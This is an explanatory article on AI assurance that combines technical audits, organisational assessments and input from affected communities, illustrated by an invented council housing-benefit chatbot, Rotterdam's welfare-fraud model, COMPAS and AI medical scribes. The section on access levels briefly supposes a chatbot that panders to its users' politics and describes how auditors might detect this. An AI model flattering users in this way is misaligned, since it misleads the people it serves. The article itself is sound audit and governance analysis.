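# Combining technical audits, organisational assessments and affected-community input in AI assurance

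## What AI assurance is and the three questions it has to answer

AI assurance means gathering and evaluating evidence about whether an AI system is fit for a stated use, and communicating the result to people deciding whether to buy, use, regulate or rely on it. The term comes from accountancy and is now also used in fields such as cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system functions, evaluating its risks and effects against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the findings inside and outside the organisation. The government calls the goal "justified trust", meaning confidence based on evidence rather than the supplier's word.

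In an invented example, a city council in England wants to put a chatbot on its website to advise tenants on housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. A software company has built the chatbot on a large language model that it rents from one of the big AI developers. Tenants would ask whether they qualify, how much they might receive and what changes in their circumstances they must report. Council staff would still decide every claim, but a wrong answer can cost a family money, because a tenant who is wrongly told she does not qualify may never apply.

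### Audits, impact assessments and certificates

The UK government considers no assurance technique a "silver bullet" and expects organisations to combine several. The main techniques differ in what the assessor examines.

| Form of assurance | What the assessor does | In the case of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technical audit | Tests data, a model or its outputs against stated criteria; a bias audit, for instance, looks for unfair differences between groups | Puts scripted questions to the chatbot and compares its answers with the benefit rules |
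| Compliance audit | Reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies, regulations and the law | Checks how the council stores tenants' conversations |
| Impact assessment | Forecasts effects on people, usually before deployment, and documents the forecast | Records who could lose out if the chatbot errs, or if it replaces the phone line |
| Certification | Confirms that a product, process, person or management system meets set requirements | Issues a certificate for the way the software company manages AI |
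| Accreditation | Confirms that the certifying body is competent and impartial | Examines the firm that issued the certificate |

A certificate can cover less than a buyer assumes. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This certificate would give the council some evidence about the software company's procedures, but not about whether the chatbot answers housing benefit questions correctly.

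The line between an audit and assurance is less settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from accounting, where an audit verifies a firm's records and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. On its account, an AI audit concentrates on outcomes, usually happens after deployment and tends to be punitive. Assurance covers both process and outcomes throughout a system's life, aims at improvement, and includes an audit as one large part. Other writers use "audit" for nearly all of this. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of the field by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found no common vocabulary, so a claim that somebody has "audited" a system means little unless the reader knows what they examined.

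It also matters who does the examining. Independent assurance is done by a body separate from both the developer and the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. This is often called "third-party" assurance, but definitions of a third party differ. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the EU, classes audits by employees as first-party, audits by contractors as second-party, and only audits by organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer as third-party. Kim and colleagues require only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A consultancy that the software company pays to test the chatbot would therefore be a third party for Kim and colleagues but a second party under the stricter scheme. The stricter scheme responds to a real problem, since an assessor who depends on the client for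 the next contract has a reason to be lenient. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that weaken this dependence.

### Who takes part

In the example, the council is the deployer, and the software company and the firm that trained the underlying model are both developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if auditors have examined that model too. They also accept that auditing the model is not enough and that high-risk settings need their own assessments at the point of deployment. The assessor is whoever gathers and judges the evidence, who could be a council employee, a hired firm or a university team.

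It is easy to confuse users, affected people and the general public, and assessors who do so may ask the wrong people. The chatbot's users are the tenants who type questions into it and any council advisers who consult it while on the phone. The affected community also includes the pensioner whose daughter types the question for him, the children in a tenant's flat, and the tenant who never goes online but whose phone line to the council now closes at noon. The general public is everyone in the city, most of whom will never claim housing benefit but who pay for the service and elect the councillors.

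These groups know different things. Users can report whether the answers are clear, but they may be satisfied with a fluent answer that is wrong. Affected people know how a mistake would harm them and what they fear. Members of the public can judge whether the chatbot is a proper way to spend money and run a service, but they do not bear the consequences. A poll in which most residents approve of it could hide strong objections among the minority who live on the benefit. Every evaluation of risk should include the Ada Lovelace Institute's question, "a risk to who?"

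In practice, assurance reaches affected people last. Kim and colleagues distinguish six roles (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities), and they tried their framework on a tool that a public agency was testing for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed one leader, three people who had designed, developed and deployed the tool, and three end-users, but nobody in need of housing. One end-user, who knew people in need of housing first-hand, doubted that they would understand the interview questions at all. That is at least as much a reason to rewrite the questions as to leave people out, and Kim and colleagues recommend rephrasing them for non-technical participants and interviewing impacted communities in future work. The UK government's introduction has a similar gap. It describes seven kinds of body that support assurance, including regulators,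 professional bodies and civil society organisations. It lists "affected individuals" as an audience for five of them but gives them no role of their own.

### The three questions

The council needs to answer three questions. Does the chatbot work as claimed, and for whom? Can the council use it safely? Do the people affected find the use acceptable, and what harms do they see? A technical audit addresses the first question. An organisational assessment addresses the second by examining whether the council has the people, rules, contracts and monitoring it needs. The third requires asking the people affected, who may know of harms that no outsider would think to look for.

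A good answer on performance does not settle the other two questions. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) draws a comparison from environmental studies, where a power plant can produce electricity reliably for years while polluting everything around it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole. The chatbot could fail in at least three ways that show why the questions need separate evidence.

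Suppose first that the chatbot handles steady wages correctly but averages irregular earnings over the wrong period, so that it wrongly tells some people on zero-hours contracts that they earn too much to qualify. A technical auditor would find this by running hundreds of pairs of questions that differ only in the pattern of earnings and comparing the answers with the rules. The tenants would probably not find it, because each sees only one plausible answer, and those who give up as a result never learn that they qualified. An assessor reading the council's policies and contracts would have no reason to suspect the error either.

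Now suppose the chatbot passes every test in March, and the benefit rates change in April. Nobody at the council is responsible for checking that the software company has updated the figures, and the contract sets no deadline for the update, so the chatbot quotes last year's rates for weeks. The auditor's report was accurate when she signed it, and tenants who tried the chatbot in March got correct answers. An organisational assessor would have found the gap by asking who was responsible for making sure the rates were updated.

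The third failure can occur without any error. Tenants believe that the council's fraud investigators read the conversations. A woman whose partner has begun staying several nights a week wants to know whether she must report it, but decides that asking the chatbot is too dangerous. She does not report it, and a year later the council demands repayment. Technical auditors have no benefit to lose, so they would ask the chatbot the same question and record a correct reply. The council's privacy policy may be lawful and well drafted. Only conversations with claimants are likely to reveal this fear, and some claimants may say that they do not want a chatbot involved in this kind of question, however the council handles the data.

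These blind spots are likely rather than inevitable. A thorough tester might simulate a change of rates, and an assessor with experience of benefits work might guess at the fear of investigators. But each would be following a hunch about something their usual method doesn't cover, so the council could not count on it.

Assessments meant to answer more than one of these questions can easily end up covering less than planned. Kim and colleagues designed their framework to examine both process and outcomes, but in their two trials they collected no data on outcomes such as model performance and interviewed no affected people. Their evidence was almost entirely about how the organisations had gone about the work. It was still useful. At a large private firm, one designer said the team making a tool for tagging business documents was "building something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues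 learned that the tool had never gone into use, partly because its makers had not properly consulted the staff it was for.

### Where the combination came from

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published a procedure for public agencies that combined expert review with public challenge. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an agency disclose any automated decision system before acquiring it, assess the system's likely effects itself, and plan access for outside researchers to review it once in use. The public could comment, and affected people could challenge an inadequate assessment. The procedure was modelled on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies must prepare. Reisman and colleagues conceded that these statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, but credited them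 with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values. They also insisted on covering systems that agencies acquire without buying them, such as the analytics software that the company Palantir gave to the New Orleans police. Because the software was free, it was less visible to the city council. The procedure was meant to settle "where – or if" the use of a system is acceptable. Under it, the tenants in the example could have objected before the council signed a contract.

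In January 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed SMACTR, a framework for companies to audit their own AI systems. They argued that outside auditors could usually see only a system's outputs and tended to arrive after it had already harmed people. Under SMACTR, a team of employees works through scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection before launch, with access to training data and intermediate models. The audit can end in a decision to abandon the product. But the auditors lack independence, because they work for the company and measure the product largely against the company's own declared principles. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the framework also does not formally require the company to publish the result.

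Neither approach gave affected people much of a role in the examination itself, and from about 2021 researchers pressed for them to have one. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) warned that fairness research can lose touch with what affected communities care about, and suggested that volunteers might share their own data with auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed the auditing field and made six recommendations, one of which was to directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) gave the wider movement a name. It drew on published research and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners, and reported that what counted as participation varied enormously and that it was hard to tell how much real say any given approach gave participants.

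Practice varied just as widely. Canada made an impact assessment mandatory for its public sector, in which the project team itself answers 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. The Ada Lovelace Institute worked with England's National Health Service to design an impact assessment for access to medical images, in which patients and members of the public join a workshop to identify possible harms.

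### Assurance in 2026

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It also says that the quality of their services is unclear, that technical standards are still developing and that clients often withhold information assessors need. The government considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but judged the market too immature for either and chose to begin by building a profession. A consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, started this work in June 2026. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association techUK, the field still has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

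Demand is also low. In March 2026 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, reported in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that deployers seldom engage independent assessors and request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. Such monitoring would have caught the out-of-date benefit rates. One of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice among developers of the most capable models, as of January 2026, on the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and judged the top two not yet feasible.

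The role of affected people in AI assurance is also unsettled internationally. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South, and inclusion was one of its official themes. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* called for civil society groups to take part in negotiating and drafting the official outcomes, including those on assurance, and not only in discussion panels. It also called for developing countries to build their own approaches to assurance with local experts and communities. The British consortium that began work less than four months later has an industry advisory group led by techUK. Its first-year tasks are a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients. techUK's account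 of these tasks does not mention a role for affected communities.

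## Technical audits: what testing a system can and cannot show

A technical audit is the form of assurance most likely to produce numerical results. The conclusions an auditor can draw from them depend on the choices she makes before testing and on how much the developer lets her see.

### From scope to follow-up

An audit usually has seven steps: scope, criteria, access, test design, measurement, report and follow-up. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of audit practice, puts harms discovery before these steps. Harms discovery means finding out what could go wrong and for whom, and it can start from reports by people the system has already affected.

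The scope sets out exactly what the auditor will test. For the housing benefit chatbot, it has to name the version, the rented language model the chatbot runs on, the documents it draws on and the languages it has to handle. An auditor who tested only the rented model would miss a mistake in the documents. The auditor also has to decide what counts as reasonable use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) identifies this as a source of ambiguity in audits of deployed systems. A tenant who types "they stopped my money why" is using the chatbot reasonably, but a set of neatly worded test questions would leave out messages like hers.

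Audit criteria define "works well" precisely enough for the auditor to tell whether the system has failed. The auditor might require the right answer on eligibility in 98% of test cases overall and in at least 95% for every type of household. Some fields already have a threshold. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment, a hiring process raises suspicion of discrimination if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. Where no threshold exists, the council and the auditor have to agree on one, preferably before anyone has seen a result.

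The auditor designs the tests once she knows what access she has. Paired questions, like those about irregular earnings, isolate the effect of one detail, while questions sampled from real use show how the system performs in ordinary use. She should keep the questions private. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Vadlamani and colleagues point to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars that met emissions limits in the laboratory exceeded them on the road.

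An auditor needs to estimate the uncertainty in a score as well as the score itself. Suppose she asks the chatbot 300 questions and finds no wrong answers. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would still get all 300 right about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). She can therefore say, with the customary 95% confidence, only that the chatbot errs less than about 1% of the time. If tenants ask it 60,000 questions a year, it could still give up to about 600 wrong answers. Even this estimate holds only if her questions resemble the tenants'.

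The audit report should state the version tested, the method, the auditor's level of access and anything the auditor left out, because readers cannot interpret the results without this information. The developer then fixes the faults, and the auditor tests again because a repair can break something else. Vadlamani and colleagues want this follow-up to be continuous, with auditors repeatedly estimating the risk that a deployed system has drifted outside its agreed limits.

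### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, borrowing some of the names from software testing.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can conclude | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Put questions or cases to the system and study the results | That certain faults exist, and how common they are among the inputs she tried | Why they occur, and whether untried inputs are safe |
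| Some internal information ("grey-box") | Also see, for instance, the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | That faults exist which a blind search would probably miss | Most causes |
| The whole model ("white-box") | Also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it | How it behaves under much stronger attacks, whether it has hidden abilities and, sometimes, what causes a fault | Where the training data came from and how the deployer uses the system |
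| Data, code and documents ("outside-the-box") | Read training data, source code, design records and the developer's own test results | Whether a fault goes back to the data or to a design decision | How the finished system behaves, unless she can also query it |

Testing a system's outputs can prove that it has a fault but cannot rule faults out, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who can also read the model's internal activity can check whether a simple classifier can identify the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than a large set of conversations without pandering. Casper and colleagues concede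 that such methods are still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that output access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system in question, works on every type of model and carries less risk of exposing trade secrets. An auditor can also query an AI system thousands of times, which she could not do with a human recruiter. The results will match the system's behaviour in practice only if the developer gives the auditor the same version that it gives the public and her queries are like the public's, so the paper's claim that they are bound to match is too strong. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that outputs are useful, but they object to audits that examine only outputs.

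Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside access to the most capable models was often limited to outputs and remained at the developer's discretion, although government institutes in Britain and the United States, and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, had had deeper access in some exercises. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the highest level, which it describes as experimental, evaluators would get details of the training data, the developer's full internal test reports and more than 20 business days to work.

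### Two ways of being wrong about people

Many public bodies use models to sort people, for example into those officials should investigate and those they should leave alone. An auditor who knows the truth about each person can sort them into four groups, together called a confusion matrix. True positives are people the model rightly flags, and false positives are people it wrongly flags. False negatives are people it should have flagged but missed, and true negatives are people it rightly did not flag.

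Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in group A warrant investigation, as do 100 of the 1,000 in group B. In each group, the model finds 60% of these people, and 40% of its flags are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 60 |
| False negatives | 80 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 40 |
| True negatives | 720 | 860 |
| Detection rate (share found of those who warrant investigation) | 120/200 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
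| False discovery rate (share of flags that are wrong) | 80/200 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate (share flagged of those who do not warrant investigation) | 80/800 = 10% | 40/900 = 4.4% |

The model treats the groups identically on two of the measures, but on the third, an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

This is a matter of arithmetic, and it would happen with any imperfect model that had these rates. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who warrant investigation. Let *d* be the detection rate and *q* the false discovery rate. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *dpN*. These correct flags make up a share of 1 − *q* of all its flags, so the total number of flags is *dpN*/(1 − *q*), and the number of wrong ones is *q* times that. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not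 warrant investigation gives

false positive rate = *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

The false positive rate is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 10% for group A and 0.6 × 0.111 × 0.667 = 4.4% for group B. If *d* and *q* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false flags or finds nobody. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this relation in slightly different notation.

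The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly, which is the false discovery rate. An auditor can avoid the confusion by reporting each rate as a fraction as well as a percentage.

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements were correct. Because 51% of the black defendants reoffended,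 against 39% of the white defendants, a rating that was equally reliable for both could not also have had equal error rates.

### Why testing cannot choose the measure

Suppose a city requires that innocent people in groups A and B face the same risk of investigation. It could lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4% while holding the share of wrong flags at 40% in each group, but the model would then find only 27% of the cases in group A, or 53 people instead of 120. Or it could raise group B's rate to 10% by flagging another 50 innocent people there. This would make 60% of the flags in group B wrong without helping anyone in group A.

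*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar trade-off, using a risk score that means the same thing in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With one cut-off for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, respectively. Lowering the cut-off for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and also nearly equalises the share of cases missed. But by the formula above, only about 54% of the flags in that group would then be correct, compared with 73% in the other group.

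An auditor can calculate all these figures, but the city must still decide which to equalise. Investigators have reason to want a flag to mean the same thing whoever it concerns, while an innocent claimant has reason to care about her chance of a visit from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both positions to the principle of treating like cases alike. They differ on whether like cases are people with the same score or people who behaved in the same way. Some philosophers hold that a fair score must provide the same evidence for every group. Others judge whether the decision-maker shows equal care for each group by how many false alarms it accepts for every case it misses.

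Comparing false positive rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's rate depends on how risk is spread within it, and can even fall when predictions get worse. The rate can also fall without helping anyone. If 800 more people joined group A, and none of them warranted investigation or was flagged, the group's false positive rate would drop from 10% to 5%, but the same 80 innocent people would still be investigated.

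People can also disagree about how serious each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Where a high score brings help instead of punishment, a false positive may even benefit the person. She writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". This seems right, and it means that someone with the authority to make such choices should hear from people affected by each kind of error and then choose the measure before the auditor starts counting errors.

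### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The model drew on 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. In some investigations, officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

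A team of journalists led by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) audited the model with access to its internal workings. Lighthouse had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, only Rotterdam handed over the code and, after nearly two years, the model itself. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising it instead, but the file containing them also included the data, without names or postcodes. Rotterdam later said this should not have happened. The journalists still lacked the labels recording which people the city had found to have committed fraud.

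They therefore could not calculate false positive or false discovery rates for any group. They could still test whether the model flagged groups at different rates, counting the top 10% of scores as flags. First they compared the scores of real people in the training data, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran both through the model. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from gender. The model's 315 variables allowed far too many combinations of characteristics to test them all, so the team interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations to help decide which ones to try.

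The model flagged more than twice as many people when the team gave everyone poor Dutch as when it gave everyone good Dutch. When the team changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Parents appeared among the high scores about 1.7 times as often as their numbers would suggest, but giving everyone one child raised the number flagged by only 9%, so most of the gap came from other things parents have in common. A migrant mother's profile was over five times as likely to reach the threshold as a single Dutch man's. Turkish speakers, however, were under-represented among the high scores.

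Some of the most damaging findings required no experiment. Age affected the score more than any other factor, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of recipients. If that was the baseline for the evaluation, roughly two in three flags would have been wrong.

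Braun and colleagues acknowledge that young people might really break the rules more often, which the team could not check without the labels. Even the labels might not have settled the question, because some came from anonymous tips and from campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Copying and altering records also creates unlikely people, such as a man over 60 with a small child. The team repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

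Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. But the city had stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists published in March 2023, so their audit did not cause that decision. According to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city stopped after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results. The journalists' audit still gives by far the fuller account of what was wrong with the model.

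### When the output is free text

Auditors of a welfare model can count the cases it flags, but a system that writes text can make errors that nobody listed beforehand. AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes, are a common example. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 are in use in England's health service and that none is regulated as a medical device.

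In August 2026, Sebastian Fox and three co-authors posted an audit in which they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of the errors. In a test consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the thumb spica as applied. A program that checked whether each medical term in the note also occurred in the conversation would have missed this error. To catch it, a reader or a much better program would have to recognise that the clinician had changed the plan.

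According to its subtitle, the audit *One note in three* describes both the count and "the instrument that counted it". The instrument matters because any error rate for free text depends on the rules for counting. If 1% of sentences are wrong and a note has 40 sentences, about a third of notes contain an error, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different figures from the same test. The auditor must also decide whether an omission counts as an error, and whether a misspelt street is as bad as a wrong dose. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) offers one method for medical summaries, though Pimenta works for the vendor Tortus AI and so has an interest in how the industry counts errors.

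In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests for AI systems. They found that 81% covered only risks known in advance, and 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and about a third said which risks they left out. Yu and colleagues also suggest weighting results by how often each kind of request occurs in real use. For example, one older model refused similar shares of requests involving self-harm (97.8%) and hate (95.1%). Because hateful requests are more common, Yu and colleagues estimate that about seven in every 100,000 real queries would be hateful requests that the model did not refuse, compared with one for self-harm.

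### Which audits changed anything

An audit can find a fault that nobody then fixes. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with audits by journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and government bodies. The effects of the academic studies were often unclear. Those that led to visible change tended to criticise a company by name and to attract attention from the press, activists or regulators. *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face-analysis products, led to improvements in those products.

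Journalists had the greatest effect. Work by ProPublica and The Markup helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients, and helped bring about a settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Audits that the audited company paid for had less effect. The recruitment firm HireVue commissioned an audit of its hiring assessments and set the scope itself. It announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

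Birhane and colleagues conclude that the choice of target, the goals and the specificity of the demands matter more than the details of the testing or whether the auditor works inside or outside the company. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they picked several of the non-academic auditors for their prominence and counted press coverage as an effect. Their survey is a good guide to how successful audits work, but it cannot be used to estimate how often audits succeed.

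A companion study, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), found that auditors' tools are concentrated on testing. It drew on a catalogue of 390 tools and interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. More than 180 tools helped with setting standards and more than 110 with measuring performance. Some 45 helped auditors discover harms, about a dozen supported campaigns for change and two helped communicate results. The practitioners wanted to involve affected people, as participatory audits do, but had few tools for it. They also spent much of their time interpreting data. One government auditor said that "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, and Ojewale and colleagues found no tool made for that.

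Several auditors in the interviews badly wanted more access, but a journalist warned that "inside access can actually be a trap" because the company controls what outsiders see. The journalist preferred to study outputs, since those are what affect people. Outsiders who gather their own data also take risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising using data donated by volunteers.

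Two years later, much of this still holds. Vadlamani and colleagues report that outside researchers, civil society groups and users typically have access only to a system's outputs. They propose continuous monitoring, which would suit systems that change every few weeks, but acknowledge that the correct outcomes needed to check a system may arrive late or never. A welfare office, for example, learns whether a flag was right only when it investigates, and it seldom investigates people the model did not flag.

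## Organisational assessments: can the deployer use the system safely?

Two organisations can use the same AI system and deserve opposite verdicts on whether they use it safely.

Suppose a second council buys the same version of the housing benefit chatbot. At the first council, a benefits officer reads 50 conversations every Monday, the contract requires the software company to load new benefit rates before they take effect, and any team leader can replace the chatbot with a phone number. The second council has made no such arrangements. If the chatbot quotes last year's rates in April, the first council will probably notice within a week, while the second may find out months later, when tenants appeal.

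The system can also perform differently from place to place. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* points out that a model's performance depends heavily on the data it learned from and may be worse for particular patients. Even a model with constant error rates can be useful on one ward and much less useful on another. Suppose a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, finds 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of the patients who do not have it. On a ward where one patient in ten has sepsis, 40% of the warnings are right, but where one in fifty has it, only 11% are right, and nurses have good reason to start ignoring them. An assessor would want to know whether the hospital has tested the model on its own patients and what the nurses do when a warning appears.

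### Telling a policy from a practice

Assessors mainly examine eight things. Documents show what the deployer intends, but the assessor needs other evidence to find out what its staff do.

| Element | What the documents might state | Evidence of working practice |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | One senior manager answers for the system | Staff interviewed separately name the same person, who can describe a recent decision about it |
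| Staff training | Everyone who uses the system takes a course | Staff can explain what they would do with a few doubtful outputs |
| Data protection | Staff must not put personal data into unapproved tools | Logs and sampled records show what staff have entered |
| Procurement | The contract gives a right to audit and notice of model changes | The deployer has received such a notice and tested the system again |
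| Human review | An officer checks every recommendation | Logs show the time spent on each case, and reviewers catch errors planted by the assessor |
| Monitoring | The deployer tracks errors after launch | Dated reports exist, and somebody acted on them |
| Complaints | People can challenge an output | The assessor can follow sampled complaints from first call to remedy |
| Power to stop | A named person may suspend the system | That person does so in a drill, and the replacement service copes |

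The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, combines several of these methods. Its auditors read selected policies, interview selected staff and inspect records. One of the controls in the ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI* toolkit is a privacy framework that is "documented and embedded". A document can prove that the framework is documented but not that it is embedded, so the toolkit also lists job descriptions, organisation charts and the minutes of meetings at various levels. Minutes are better evidence than a policy because they record something that happened, but they do not show whether a committee reduced the risks it discussed.

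The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, uses a similar sequence when it certifies how hospitals handle health data. Its *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* sets out a discussion of policies and then a "system tracer", in which reviewers follow a process through the organisation.

The Australian Taxation Office had a strategy for automation and AI from October 2022 and a policy on publicly available generative AI tools from December 2023. In May 2024 it had 43 AI models of its own in production. By August, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), 74% of its models in production had no completed data ethics assessment. Accounting Times reports that the auditors also found no defined roles and responsibilities for AI across the organisation, and judged its arrangements for designing, developing and deploying models "partly effective".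 An assessor who read only the strategy could have missed the lack of ethics assessments, which took no technical skill to find by listing the models and asking for the assessment of each.

Deployers can easily promise human review, but it is hard to verify. An officer who checks 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each. If the log shows that she accepted all 400, she may have been careless, or the recommendations may all have been correct. The assessor can test whether she is checking carefully by adding 20 cases with known errors and counting how many she catches.

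In September 2025, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (an American industry body), advised hospitals to reserve the right to audit vendors for compliance with data use agreements. Such a clause would let a hospital check what a vendor does with patients' records, but not how well the vendor's model works. On performance, the guidance recommends asking the vendor before purchase how it tested the tool and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also recommends agreeing who will monitor the tool and setting up a channel to tell them about model changes, though these notices are of little use unless someone at the hospital then retests the tool.

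Sampled files leave the same kind of uncertainty as sampled test questions. If an assessor finds 20 random complaint files in order, as many as 14% of the council's files could still be faulty. A drill can reveal more. For example, the manager with the authority to stop the chatbot might discover that only the software company can switch it off, that the company's help desk closes at five, or that nobody has staffed the phone line meant to replace the chatbot.

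### SAFE AI's readiness assessment

The Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI) is for humanitarian organisations, from small local charities to UN agencies. The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, created it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, using UK government funding. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) places a readiness assessment early in the process, after an organisation has defined its problem and before it chooses a particular use of AI.

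The assessment starts with six questions, including whether staff have clear guidance, whether they have a trusted way to escalate risky uses, and whether anything practical stops them from putting confidential data into AI tools. An organisation that cannot answer yes "may not be SAFE AI ready". This rule does not work for the question about whether there are obvious gaps between formal guidance and actual practice, because answering yes to it means there is a problem.

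The full Onboarding Readiness Checklist, in a companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (2026), has 33 questions in five sections. The organisation answers each question with yes, no or unclear and notes what it needs to do.

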